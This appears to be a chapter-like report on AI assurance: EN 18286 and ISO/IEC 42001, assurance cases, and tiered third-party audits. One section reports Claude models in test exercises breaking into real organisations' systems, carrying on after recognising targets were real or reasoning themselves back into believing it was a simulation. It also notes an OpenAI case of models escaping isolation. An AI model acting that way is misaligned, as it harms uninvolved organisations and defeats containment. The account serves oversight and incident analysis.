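Companies don't have to follow EN 18286. But once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal duties. Before then, the standard offers good advice but no such presumption. According to the law firm CMS, authorities can still ask questions and rebut the presumption, but the burden of proof shifts in the company's favour.

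BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced on 23 July 2026 that the standard provided a presumption of conformity with Article 17. This was premature, because the Commission had not yet cited the standard. The Commission has since cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, with legal effect from 14 October 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that providers who apply the standard now benefit from the presumption.

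The presumption doesn't extend to the rest of the Act. As of October 2026, the standards on risk management, data, accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight were still in development. A provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to meet the Act's requirements for a quality system, but not its requirements for accuracy.

Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may use internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards (ones the Commission has cited) for the Act's technical requirements. Without such standards, they would need a notified body.

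### How EN 18286 differs from ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 already existed when the EU needed a standard for the AI Act, but the EU's AI Office judged in May 2024 that it was not fully aligned with the Act, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

Naderi and colleagues summarise the difference as two questions. For ISO/IEC 42001, the question is whether an organisation governs its development and use of AI responsibly. For EN 18286, it is whether the provider's quality system ensures that each AI system complies with the Act throughout its life. They compare ISO/IEC 42001 with the duties in Article 17 as follows:

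| What Article 17 requires | What ISO/IEC 42001 offers |
|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the law, including conformity assessment | No equivalent |
| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | Requirements for the company's processes, and controls that it can select |
| Procedures for managing data | Controls that it can select |
| Monitoring of systems after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's own performance |
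| Reports of serious incidents | No equivalent |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | No equivalent |

The comparison slightly understates ISO/IEC 42001's coverage of incidents, because one of the standard's 38 controls is a plan for telling users about them. But telling users is different from reporting to a regulator, and a company may leave the control out if it can justify doing so.

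The two standards treat leadership, planning, staff and internal audits in much the same way. A firm with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would already have most of the organisational part of EN 18286 in place. It would mainly lack evidence about each product. For the applicant-ranking software, this evidence includes its own requirements, test results, technical file and plan for monitoring it in use.

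"Quality" also has a different meaning in EN 18286, where it means meeting legal requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO 9000 defines it as the degree to which something meets the requirements of customers and other interested parties. Software that ranks job applicants might satisfy employers because it saves them time, but it would be of poor quality under EN 18286 if it discriminated against older applicants.

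This definition works poorly for systems that aren't high-risk, because few of the legal requirements apply to them. Naderi and colleagues estimate that, for a provider of such systems, an auditor could fully assess only about 47% of the standard's clauses, and that about 16% would have no real content. They warn that a claim of "quality" is almost meaningless unless the provider declares what it is measuring itself against.

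They also describe the object of EN 18286 as the legal conformity of a defined set of AI systems, which slightly overstates its scope. By their own account, an auditor examines the quality management system, and the standard isn't a procedure for assessing products. A company that meets EN 18286 has an organised way of keeping each product lawful and can show evidence for each one. Someone still has to check whether the ranking software itself treats applicants fairly.

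### A certified developer and four break-ins

In January 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it had received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman Compliance, a certifier accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic called the certificate independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks.

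The announcement doesn't give the certificate's scope, and neither does the company's October 2025 entry in a public register, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC*. Readers can't tell from either page whether the certified management system covers safety tests on unreleased models, or the outside firms that help run them.

Those tests went wrong in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic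 and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environments.

The three cases differed quite a lot:

- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company of the same name and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model recognised that the system was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then talked itself into the view that it was still in a simulation.
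- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

A fourth case came to light later. SecurityWeek reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system in January 2026, and that Anthropic's first review missed the relevant batch of transcripts. Anthropic says that all four cases involved the same testing partner and that a further scan found no others as serious.

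In Anthropic's cases, Claude went through a connection that people had left open. Anthropic distinguishes these cases from one that OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier, in which models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from an isolated test and reach the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic at first considered its own cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it blamed both its operational security and two alignment problems, one of which was motivated reasoning by the models.

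The break-ins don't show that the certificate was wrong. It states that, within its scope, the company's management system met the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, which don't include having no incidents. The standard requires companies to have a procedure for correcting failures, which would be pointless if certified companies never had any. The tests may also have been outside the certificate's scope.

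The break-ins are still evidence about how well the management system worked. Anthropic acknowledges that someone should have checked every route to the internet before the tests began, and that either firm could have reviewed the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. ISO/IEC 42006 requires an audit team to be able to trace signs of serious incidents to the responsible part of the management system. In this case, that part is probably the company's supervision of its suppliers, which is one of the controls in ISO/IEC 42001. If the tests were in scope and Anthropic had adopted that control, an auditor might well find that the control had failed. Anthropic has promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors.

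The certificate couldn't rule out the break-ins for several reasons, one of which is timing. Anthropic began running cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, a month after it announced the certificate, and the models involved came later still. Follow-up audits are supposed to take account of such changes, but they happen only about once a year.

A risk assessment covers only the risks that people think of. Anthropic notes that a test range may look low-risk if everything in it is fictional. Its staff could have filled in every form honestly and still given the tests a low risk score.

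Most importantly, records and interviews are poor at revealing a mistake that everyone shares. Both firms believed that the models had no internet access, so an auditor would presumably have found the same belief in the records and interviews. An engineer who tried to open a web page from a test machine might have found the problem in a minute.

### The case for governance evidence

The main reason to rely on governance evidence is that it can apply to systems that don't exist yet. Four Claude models were involved in these incidents within about half a year, so a customer who depended only on test results would have needed new results for each one. If a company reliably assesses the risks of every model and has someone with the authority to stop a release, that is some reason to trust its next model too.

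Governance evidence can also show what a company does after a failure, which no test of a model can measure. Anthropic's own account allows a rough check:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | First break-in, which nobody notices |
| April | Earliest of the other three cases |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its transcripts and stops all cybersecurity evaluations |
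| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three cases |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations, one of which it fails to reach |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| August | Anthropic finds the missed transcripts, which lead it to the fourth case |

Anthropic moved quickly once it started looking. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, told organisations about intrusions they hadn't noticed, and agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. Many companies would have been slower or kept quiet. But the first break-in went undetected for about seven months because nobody was watching the tests closely enough, and Anthropic began its review only because a competitor reported a similar problem.

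It isn't clear whether the certificate contributed to the quick response or the slow detection. Anthropic might have acted the same way without it. To find out whether certification makes companies safer, researchers would have to compare incidents at certified and uncertified developers that do similar work. Careful companies are probably more likely to seek certificates, so the comparison would have to account for that. Researchers would also need to know about incidents that companies don't disclose. A certified company with good monitoring might report more failures than a company that doesn't look for them.

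As with process records, the absence of governance evidence is probably more informative than its presence. A company that can't say who is responsible for the risks of its models is unlikely to respond well when one of them breaks into a database. A certificate shows that the company has at least answered such questions to an auditor's satisfaction. According to BSI, only 24% of business leaders have an AI governance programme, although BSI has an interest in showing that more of them need one.

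A customer can learn more by asking for the records behind the certificate. The most useful are likely to be records of failures, including how long each went unnoticed, who found it, and what the company changed afterwards. If the next unplanned internet connection also goes unnoticed for seven months, the promised changes won't have worked, regardless of what auditors find in the files.

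## How assurance cases combine different kinds of evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular claim is true. If the claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. A buyer might have a proof about one component, test results, the developer's process records and a certificate for the developer's management system. An assurance case for the product would set out why these together give the buyer a reason to use it. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that makers of safety-critical systems have used such cases for more than fifty years.

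### A linen robot, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry linen along its corridors. A neural network uses a camera to steer the robot around people. Separately, a laser scanner and a short conventional program cut the power to the motors if anything comes within a metre.

The case begins with the top claim that the robot will hit a person no more than once in 100,000 encounters. It then states the context in which the claim applies, which is the ground floor of this hospital, a top speed of one metre per second, the current software and the next twelve months. Without this context, nobody could say what would count as evidence against the claim.

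The engineers then break the top claim into smaller ones that they can support directly. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, distinguishes four kinds of evidence, and the robot's case needs all of them:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| When the scanner reports an object within a metre, the stop program cuts the power within 0.05 seconds | A machine-checked proof | Proof |
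| With the stop program switched off, the neural network still avoids people in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters | 2,995 staged encounters without a collision | Empirical: data, with statistical uncertainty |
| The robot runs the same software versions that the engineers proved and tested | Build records, which a second engineer has reviewed | Engineering: an assumption with good support but no proof |
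| The hospital permits the robot only on the ground floor and accepts the risk that remains | A signed decision by the safety manager | Organisational: a recorded decision by someone with the authority to make it |

The number of staged encounters comes from the formula for failure-free trials.

A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are doubts that could defeat the argument. The scanner's beam is at knee height, so it would pass over a patient who has fallen to the floor. The proof is still correct, since it covers only what happens after the scanner reports something, but it no longer supports the conclusion that the robot stops for people. This is an undercutting defeater, because it breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim itself is false, such as a video of the robot hitting someone.

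The engineers add a second scanner near the floor. They add a fifth sub-claim, that the scanners detect anyone within a metre, standing or lying, and that the brakes stop the robot within that distance. More tests support this sub-claim. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, recommends keeping each defeater in the case along with what the engineers did about it. A later reviewer can then see which problems the engineers considered, and may notice one they missed.

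Engineers often draw an assurance case as a tree, with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the leaves. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a textbook example about a control system. A box at the side contains the assumption that all hazards have been identified. Almost everything else in the tree depends on that assumption, and no tool can check it.

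### Why Tan treats only proofs as discharged

Tan uses the term "obligation" for each condition that a guarantee depends on. A proof discharges its obligation, while process, testing and governance evidence only satisfy theirs "with stated evidence".

A valid proof leaves no doubt about the statement it proves, but the other evidence is less conclusive. The network could have got through 2,995 trials without a failure by luck, even if its failure rate is unacceptable. The engineer who reviewed the build records could have missed a wrong version. The safety manager's signature shows that someone with authority accepted the risk, but not how large the risk is. Tan's wording reminds readers of these doubts, which a column of identical ticks would hide.

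A single proof usually comes with some unproved obligations. Tan treats approval of the formal specification as a recorded decision, not a proof that the specification is faithful. If engineers have only tested the checking tool on examples, the evidence for its soundness is engineering evidence.

Tan also declines to rank the resulting guarantees on one scale. A proof of a trivial property may be worth much less than a good statistical result about an important one.

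In a trial of the framework, Tan divided the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing into 17 units of work. An AI system wrote the program that defines the part's shape, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses also looked good, but there wasn't enough evidence that the calculation was fine-grained enough to trust, so Tan didn't record a pass on stress and referred the question to engineering judgement. The trial shows that the rule can prevent a pass even when the results look good, but it was one small study run by the framework's own author, and it doesn't establish that the wing part is safe.

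### Confidence in the whole case

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the robot's five sub-claims, and the top claim needs all five. (Here 95% is a degree of belief, not the confidence level of a statistical test.) If the five are independent, the assessor's confidence that all of them are true should be

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

They may well not be independent. For example, a careless engineer could have spoiled both the build records and the tests. Without any assumption about independence, the assessor can still add up the doubts. Each sub-claim has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false can't exceed 25%:

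P(all five true) ≥ 1 − (5 × 0.05) = 0.75

Joint confidence is at its floor of 75% when no two of the five sub-claims could be false together. If the sub-claims are either all true or all false, joint confidence is 95%. Dependence between sub-claims can therefore help, but an assessor who doesn't know how they depend on each other can rely only on the 75%.

Overall confidence falls quickly as sub-claims are added. Even if the proof raised its sub-claim to 100%, the other four would bring overall confidence down to 81%, assuming independence. With fifty sub-claims at 95% each, overall confidence is about 8% if they are independent, and the guaranteed minimum is zero. Real cases can be much bigger. Yu and colleagues mention that a safety case for air traffic control may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

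The calculation also assumes that the five sub-claims are enough. The engineers' original four were well supported but missed the case of the fallen patient, which the reviewer noticed. An assessor who thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument misses another such case should lower the floor from 75% to 65%.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a more refined method. It treats groups of sub-claims differently depending on how independent and diverse they are, and how they remove doubts about the claim above them. This seems sensible, because two tests that share a flaw shouldn't count as separate reasons for confidence. The assessor still has to supply the starting numbers.

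### The chance that a design is imperfect

Proof is also hard to combine with test results in an assurance case, because a proof or a careful development process supports the claim that a program is correct, while safety targets usually concern how often something fails. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, connects the two using the probability that software is perfect, an idea from the statistician Bev Littlewood.

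"Perfect" here means that the software will never suffer a critical failure, however long people use it. This is a stronger property than meeting a specification, because the specification might be wrong. Perfect software never fails, so every failure must come from the possibility that the software is imperfect:

P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

If there is a 1% chance that the robot's stop program is imperfect, and an imperfect one would fail once in a thousand uses, the chance of failure on any one use is 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000. Proofs and process records help lower the first probability, and tests help limit the second. Rushby uses this reasoning to explain why aviation's software levels require more correctness checks when the tolerable failure rate is lower. The checks make it more likely that the software has no critical faults.

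Over 10,000 uses, a program known to fail once in 100,000 uses has about a 10% chance of failing at least once. This possibly perfect program has only a 1% chance, because it almost certainly fails if it is imperfect and otherwise never does. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* gives this difference as one reason to use the probability of perfection, since an assessor may care most about whether a single system gets through its whole life without a failure.

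The same two numbers appear in a slightly different calculation in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012). The paper considers a complex channel that sometimes fails, backed up by a simple channel that may be perfect. The robot has this structure. We assume a 0.001 chance that its neural network fails to avoid someone and a 0.01 chance that its stop system is imperfect.

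Engineers can't normally multiply the failure rates of two channels, because an encounter that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Littlewood and Rushby show that engineers can instead multiply the failure rate of the main channel (here, the network) by the probability that the backup (the stop system) is imperfect. Whether the backup is perfect doesn't vary between encounters, so a main channel failure on a hard encounter doesn't make the backup more likely to be imperfect. They also assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect backup fails every time the main channel does. The product is again 0.00001.

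They then add another 0.00001 for causes that could make both channels fail at once, bringing the total to about 0.00002. For the hospital, that is about one collision in 50,000 encounters, so the robot misses its target of one in 100,000. The fallen patient is an example of such a common cause. If the scanner can't see people on the floor and the network's training pictures didn't include any, the network can't serve as a backup when the scanner misses a fallen patient.

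### Where the numbers come from

The complex channel's failure rate is the easiest to defend. Littlewood and Rushby think random testing can establish rates down to about one in 10,000 if the tests match real use and the testers can recognise every failure.

The probability of imperfection is much harder to estimate. In principle it is the share of imperfect programs among all those that similar teams might have written for the same job, but nobody can sample programs that were never written. In practice an assessor judges it from the simplicity of the design, the scope of the proof, and the absence of failures in tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible, but they admit they have little idea what values assessors would choose, because the concept is new. The result could therefore vary a hundredfold depending on which assessor the hospital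 consults.

The figure for common causes is closer to a convention. British nuclear regulators recommend against claiming a probability below one in 100,000 for such failures, and Littlewood and Rushby use that limit. For a very reliable system, this figure makes up most of the estimated probability of failure, since improving either channel can't bring the total below it.

An assessor's beliefs about the factors may also be linked. If the network hits someone in a test because the developers misunderstood how patients move, the assessor should also become less confident in the stop program, because the same people specified it. When only confidence limits are available, Littlewood and Rushby cite the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Someone who is 95% sure that one channel fails less than once in 10,000 times, and 90% sure that the other has less than a one in 10,000 chance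 of being imperfect, can be 85% sure that the pair fails less than once in 100 million times.

The chance that the neural network is imperfect is effectively 100%, because everyone expects it to make mistakes, so the formula just gives the network's ordinary failure rate. The calculation helps with AI only if a simpler component runs alongside the network.

### Relying less on the AI or trusting it more

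In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish two perspectives. Under the dependability perspective, engineers accept that they can't understand a learned component well enough to trust it, so they design the rest of the system to need as little trust in it as possible. Under the trustworthiness perspective, they look for evidence that the component itself is sound. The two are ends of a spectrum, and many systems need some of each.

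In their position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) present a choice between "safe use of AI" and "safe AI", and firmly favour safe use. They want engineers to treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside while the system runs. They also want several layers of defence, so that no single failure causes an accident.

Some practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) think along the same lines. One advised, "Don't mention it's AI; box it in and prove it". Another, who works on telecoms infrastructure, wants one AI system to generate a product's code and a separate one to generate its guardrails, for the same reason that developers shouldn't be the only people who test their own work.

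This works well for the robot because a laser can measure distance without identifying people. It is harder for a self-driving car, whose guard probably also needs machine learning to distinguish a child from a plastic bag, and so may fail in the same cases as the main system. Using a different company's model for the guard doesn't necessarily solve this. Tan cites research by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 language models, which found substantially correlated errors, even between large models from different providers.

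It is hard to constrain a general-purpose language model with safeguards that don't themselves rely on AI. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that even specifying a correct answer is difficult for much of what people ask these models to do. They also note that a system can cause harm by working well, for example when it gives a competent answer to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. A filter that catches such answers has to interpret their meaning, so the assessor still needs evidence about an AI component.

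Bloomfield and Rushby call the alignment of opaque models "an intractable problem" and want developers to stop pursuing it. They may be right that it is intractable, given how little tests can establish about hidden objectives, but their recommendation seems too strong. An assurance case that relies on a simple guard will nearly always be more convincing than one that relies on the model. But people will use these systems even when no such guard exists, and weak evidence about the model is then better than none.

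### Cases for systems that keep changing

A traditional safety case could remain unchanged until the system was next redesigned. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this doesn't suit AI. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. There may be no agreed right answer to test against, so the case has to argue that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. A supplier may also change a model without notifying the companies that build on it.

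Lee and colleagues offer templates for assurance cases, with three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence. They apply the method to an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Templates should make cases easier to write and compare, but they could also make it easier to produce a plausible case without much thought.

The US Defense Department has a similar concern about change. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. Under this framework, a system counts as assured only while the maintenance activities continue.

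Maintaining an assurance case is still mostly slow manual work, but several groups are trying to automate the part that involves proofs. Yan and colleagues translate structured requirements into formal properties, run the appropriate verification tools on a model of the robot's software, and insert the results into the assurance case. They tried this on an unscrewing robot, a mail robot, an underwater vehicle's safety monitor and a high-voltage controller. If the software model changes, the tools can repeat the proofs and update the evidence automatically, but a person still has to rewrite any requirement that changes.

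*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes an assurance case for a robot that inspects nuclear stores, in which each claim can have a confidence score that monitors update while the robot works. If the score falls below a threshold such as 0.95, the claim reopens and someone has to review it. So far the team has built only the stage before deployment, where one of the two verification tools still needs manual links to the case. The reopening rule is a good idea, but it still needs a trial on a working robot.

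AI may also help review assurance cases. Yu and colleagues asked four language models to do this and found their reviews useful but sometimes wrong or too generic, so human reviewers were still necessary. The models included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which are now old, and current models may well do better. The harder part of reviewing is noticing what a case leaves out, as the reviewer did with the fallen patient.

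### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

The best-known criticism of safety cases is that engineers whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is safe, and will tend to find it. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has made this argument for years and would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet in the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft. The people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than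 thirty years. They left open about 40% of the hazards they had listed. An independent adviser was supposed to catch such problems but failed to do so.

The Haddon-Cave inquiry recommended reforming safety cases rather than abandoning them. In its view, a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the crash. Its report called for shorter documents, written by people who know the aircraft and renamed "risk cases".

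Supporters of assurance cases mainly reply that engineers should record defeaters, which are the ways their argument could fail. If the rules require this list and reviewers get credit for adding to it, the case includes the search for danger that Leveson wants. This would probably help, but it wouldn't have been enough by itself for the Nimrod. The team preparing that case had a list of hazards but didn't finish working through it, and the people who should have objected let it pass.

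Critics also complain that nobody can say how much confidence an assurance case deserves. If reviewers don't quantify their confidence, "acceptably safe" may mean little more than that they felt comfortable, but quantifying it risks false precision. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve proposed methods for calculating confidence and found plausible examples in which the methods gave misleading answers.

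*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) takes a middle position. It applies Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about the misuse of advanced AI for cyberattacks, but acknowledges that practitioners doubt whether anyone can produce a reliable absolute figure for confidence. The hope is that the figures will still support comparisons, such as which of two versions of a case is stronger or which doubt to investigate first. This more modest use is defensible. If a doubt about the scanners lowers confidence by ten points and a doubt about the build records lowers it by one, the engineers know to investigate the scanners first, even if neither figure is exactly right.

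### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published its approach to safety cases in 2023 as *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. The top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo looks for hazards in three layers: the design of the vehicle and its systems, the way the vehicle drives, and the everyday operation of the service. The company also expects to keep revising the case after the cars are on the road, and to assess how credible the argument and evidence are. Waymo published only the method, so outsiders can't check the evidence for a particular sub-claim.

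In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. Such an audit, like a management system certificate, is mainly evidence about how the company works.

The next month, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because they could drive past a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing. American drivers have to wait for such buses because children may be crossing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted at least 19 incidents since the start of the school year. Waymo reported no injuries.

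Each incident is a rebutting defeater for any sub-claim that the cars obey the rules around school buses. The top claim may also fail, depending on what Waymo counts as unreasonable risk. Most illegal passes don't hit anyone, so a company's cars could have this fault and still have a good overall crash record. But 19 passes without an injury are poor evidence that the risk to children is small. They are too few to rule out an injury rate of one in ten passes at 95% confidence, using the formula for failure-free trials.

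A continually updated safety case should accommodate a discovery like this, and in a sense Waymo's did, because the company changed the software and filed the recall. However, the Austin district said five of the incidents happened in November, after Waymo had told it software updates had dealt with the problem. The case then needed a new sub-claim, that the updates worked, and Waymo evidently relied on it before the evidence was good enough.

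## Who does the checking, with what access and independence

In the dispute over how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses, the company had far more data than the Austin school district, but the district had no incentive to say the problem was solved.

Many assessments involve a trade-off between access and independence. A developer's own staff can open any file and run any test, but their employer wants to release the product. A customer wants to know the truth but usually sees only what the seller chooses to show. An independent body has no stake as seller or buyer, but what it can find out depends on the access it is given.

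*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that uses outside assessors because insiders have conflicts of interest. The framework includes interview questions for everyone from an organisation's leaders to the people its system affects, a rubric of good practice, and a report template modelled on accounting. In a small but encouraging trial, the researchers tested it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and found problems specific to each.

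Their definition of "third-party", though, covers anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include a colleague from another department. ISO/IEC would call that colleague's assessment first-party. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also reject internal audit departments as too dependent on the company. Anyone who reads "third-party" in a report should therefore check who employs the assessor.

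### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, an accountant asks questions, looks for figures that don't fit together, and reports that nothing suggested the accounts were wrong. For reasonable assurance, the level an ordinary company audit provides, the accountant also tests the underlying records and gives an opinion that the accounts are fair. Reasonable assurance still falls short of certainty, because auditors check samples and can miss a clever fraud.

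Suppose a developer says its chatbot passed a set of safety tests before release. An assessor giving limited assurance might read the test report, question the head of safety and find no contradictions. An assessor giving reasonable assurance would probably rerun some of the tests on the released model. Both might write a favourable report, but finding no problems is weak evidence if the assessor checked very little.

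### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues extend this idea to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims, launched a nonprofit to promote such audits, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

The paper treats the whole company as what should be audited, since an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the company. An auditor might test the best-known product while a riskier internal model goes unexamined, or test a safety filter that the company relaxes a week later. Two components that are safe separately might be dangerous together. A company might also protect its public product well but store the model's weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards.

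The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The last column gives its forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Example conclusion | What it can't detect | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | Three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; concealment | Already, with early pilots done |
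| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; decision records; staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | The auditor sees all major training runs, and computing records show no undisclosed run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware suppliers | Possibly early 2027 |
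| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Hardware checks and logs confirm that the company kept to limits on fine-tuning for dangerous abilities, even if it tried to cheat | Evasion methods that even well-funded experts haven't thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor relies mostly on what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can, such as two governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty.

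Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Even the higher figures are small beside the cost of training a leading model. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that could be hired to do these audits, including METR and Apollo Research.

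The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests are a useful check on the levels. An auditor who could only query the models would have had little chance of finding them, because the evidence was in the company's test records. An AAL-2 auditor could ask for a sample of those records. But suppose that ten of the 141,006 test runs contained evidence of a break-in and the auditor read 1,000 runs chosen at random. The chance of reading at least one of the ten would be

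1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)¹⁰ ≈ 0.07

or about 7%. Software that reads every transcript would do much better, provided the company hands over every transcript.

### The forecasts so far

The date by which AAL-2 audits were forecast to become feasible has passed. The forecast depended on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect company secrets. Since then, governments and companies have promised much more outside auditing, but they haven't settled on AAL-2's depth of access. The White House's agreement with AI companies and California's new law both leave the depth of access open, and Illinois's compulsory audits don't start until 2028.

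The early-2027 date for AAL-3 now looks optimistic. Brundage and colleagues made it conditional on significant investment starting soon, and as of January they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best. They also say that someone other than the audited company must pay for an AAL-3 audit. They wanted progress on alternative ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, but AI companies will presumably pay for the external auditors they have promised to hire by then.

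### What auditors may see and publish

Companies have good reasons to restrict access. An auditor who copies a model's weights could leak them, and one who works for several competitors could carry ideas from one to another, even by accident. Privacy law and export controls may also limit what a company can show.

Other industries give outsiders controlled access to confidential information. Before a merger, for example, the buyer's advisers may study confidential files in a closed "clean room", and anyone who sees them stays out of decisions where the information would give them an unfair advantage. AI auditors could similarly work at the AI company's offices on monitored computers. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator run private tests on a private model inside protected hardware, but so far only with small systems that aren't in commercial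 use.

Auditors also need to keep their tests confidential, because a developer that sees the questions can train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's tests without permission.

Under one proposal, an auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, much as financial auditors qualify their opinion when a client withholds records. This is stricter than the rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which needn't mention that a client kept its source code from the auditors.

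A complete audit report would state its scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning, and anything the auditor could not examine. The company could correct factual errors in the draft and have its objections recorded. Its board would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted one. Some redaction is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a tester got a model to help with a biological weapon would be dangerous to publish. But readers still need to know what kind of material was removed and who decided to remove it.

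### Who pays the auditor

California's new law on independent verification organisations, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, forbids making an auditor's fee depend on its verdict. The law does let an auditor take payment at market rates from the company it assesses.

A fixed fee doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the auditor may want to be hired again. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR also needs these companies to give it access, and even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer can lose access to the next model.

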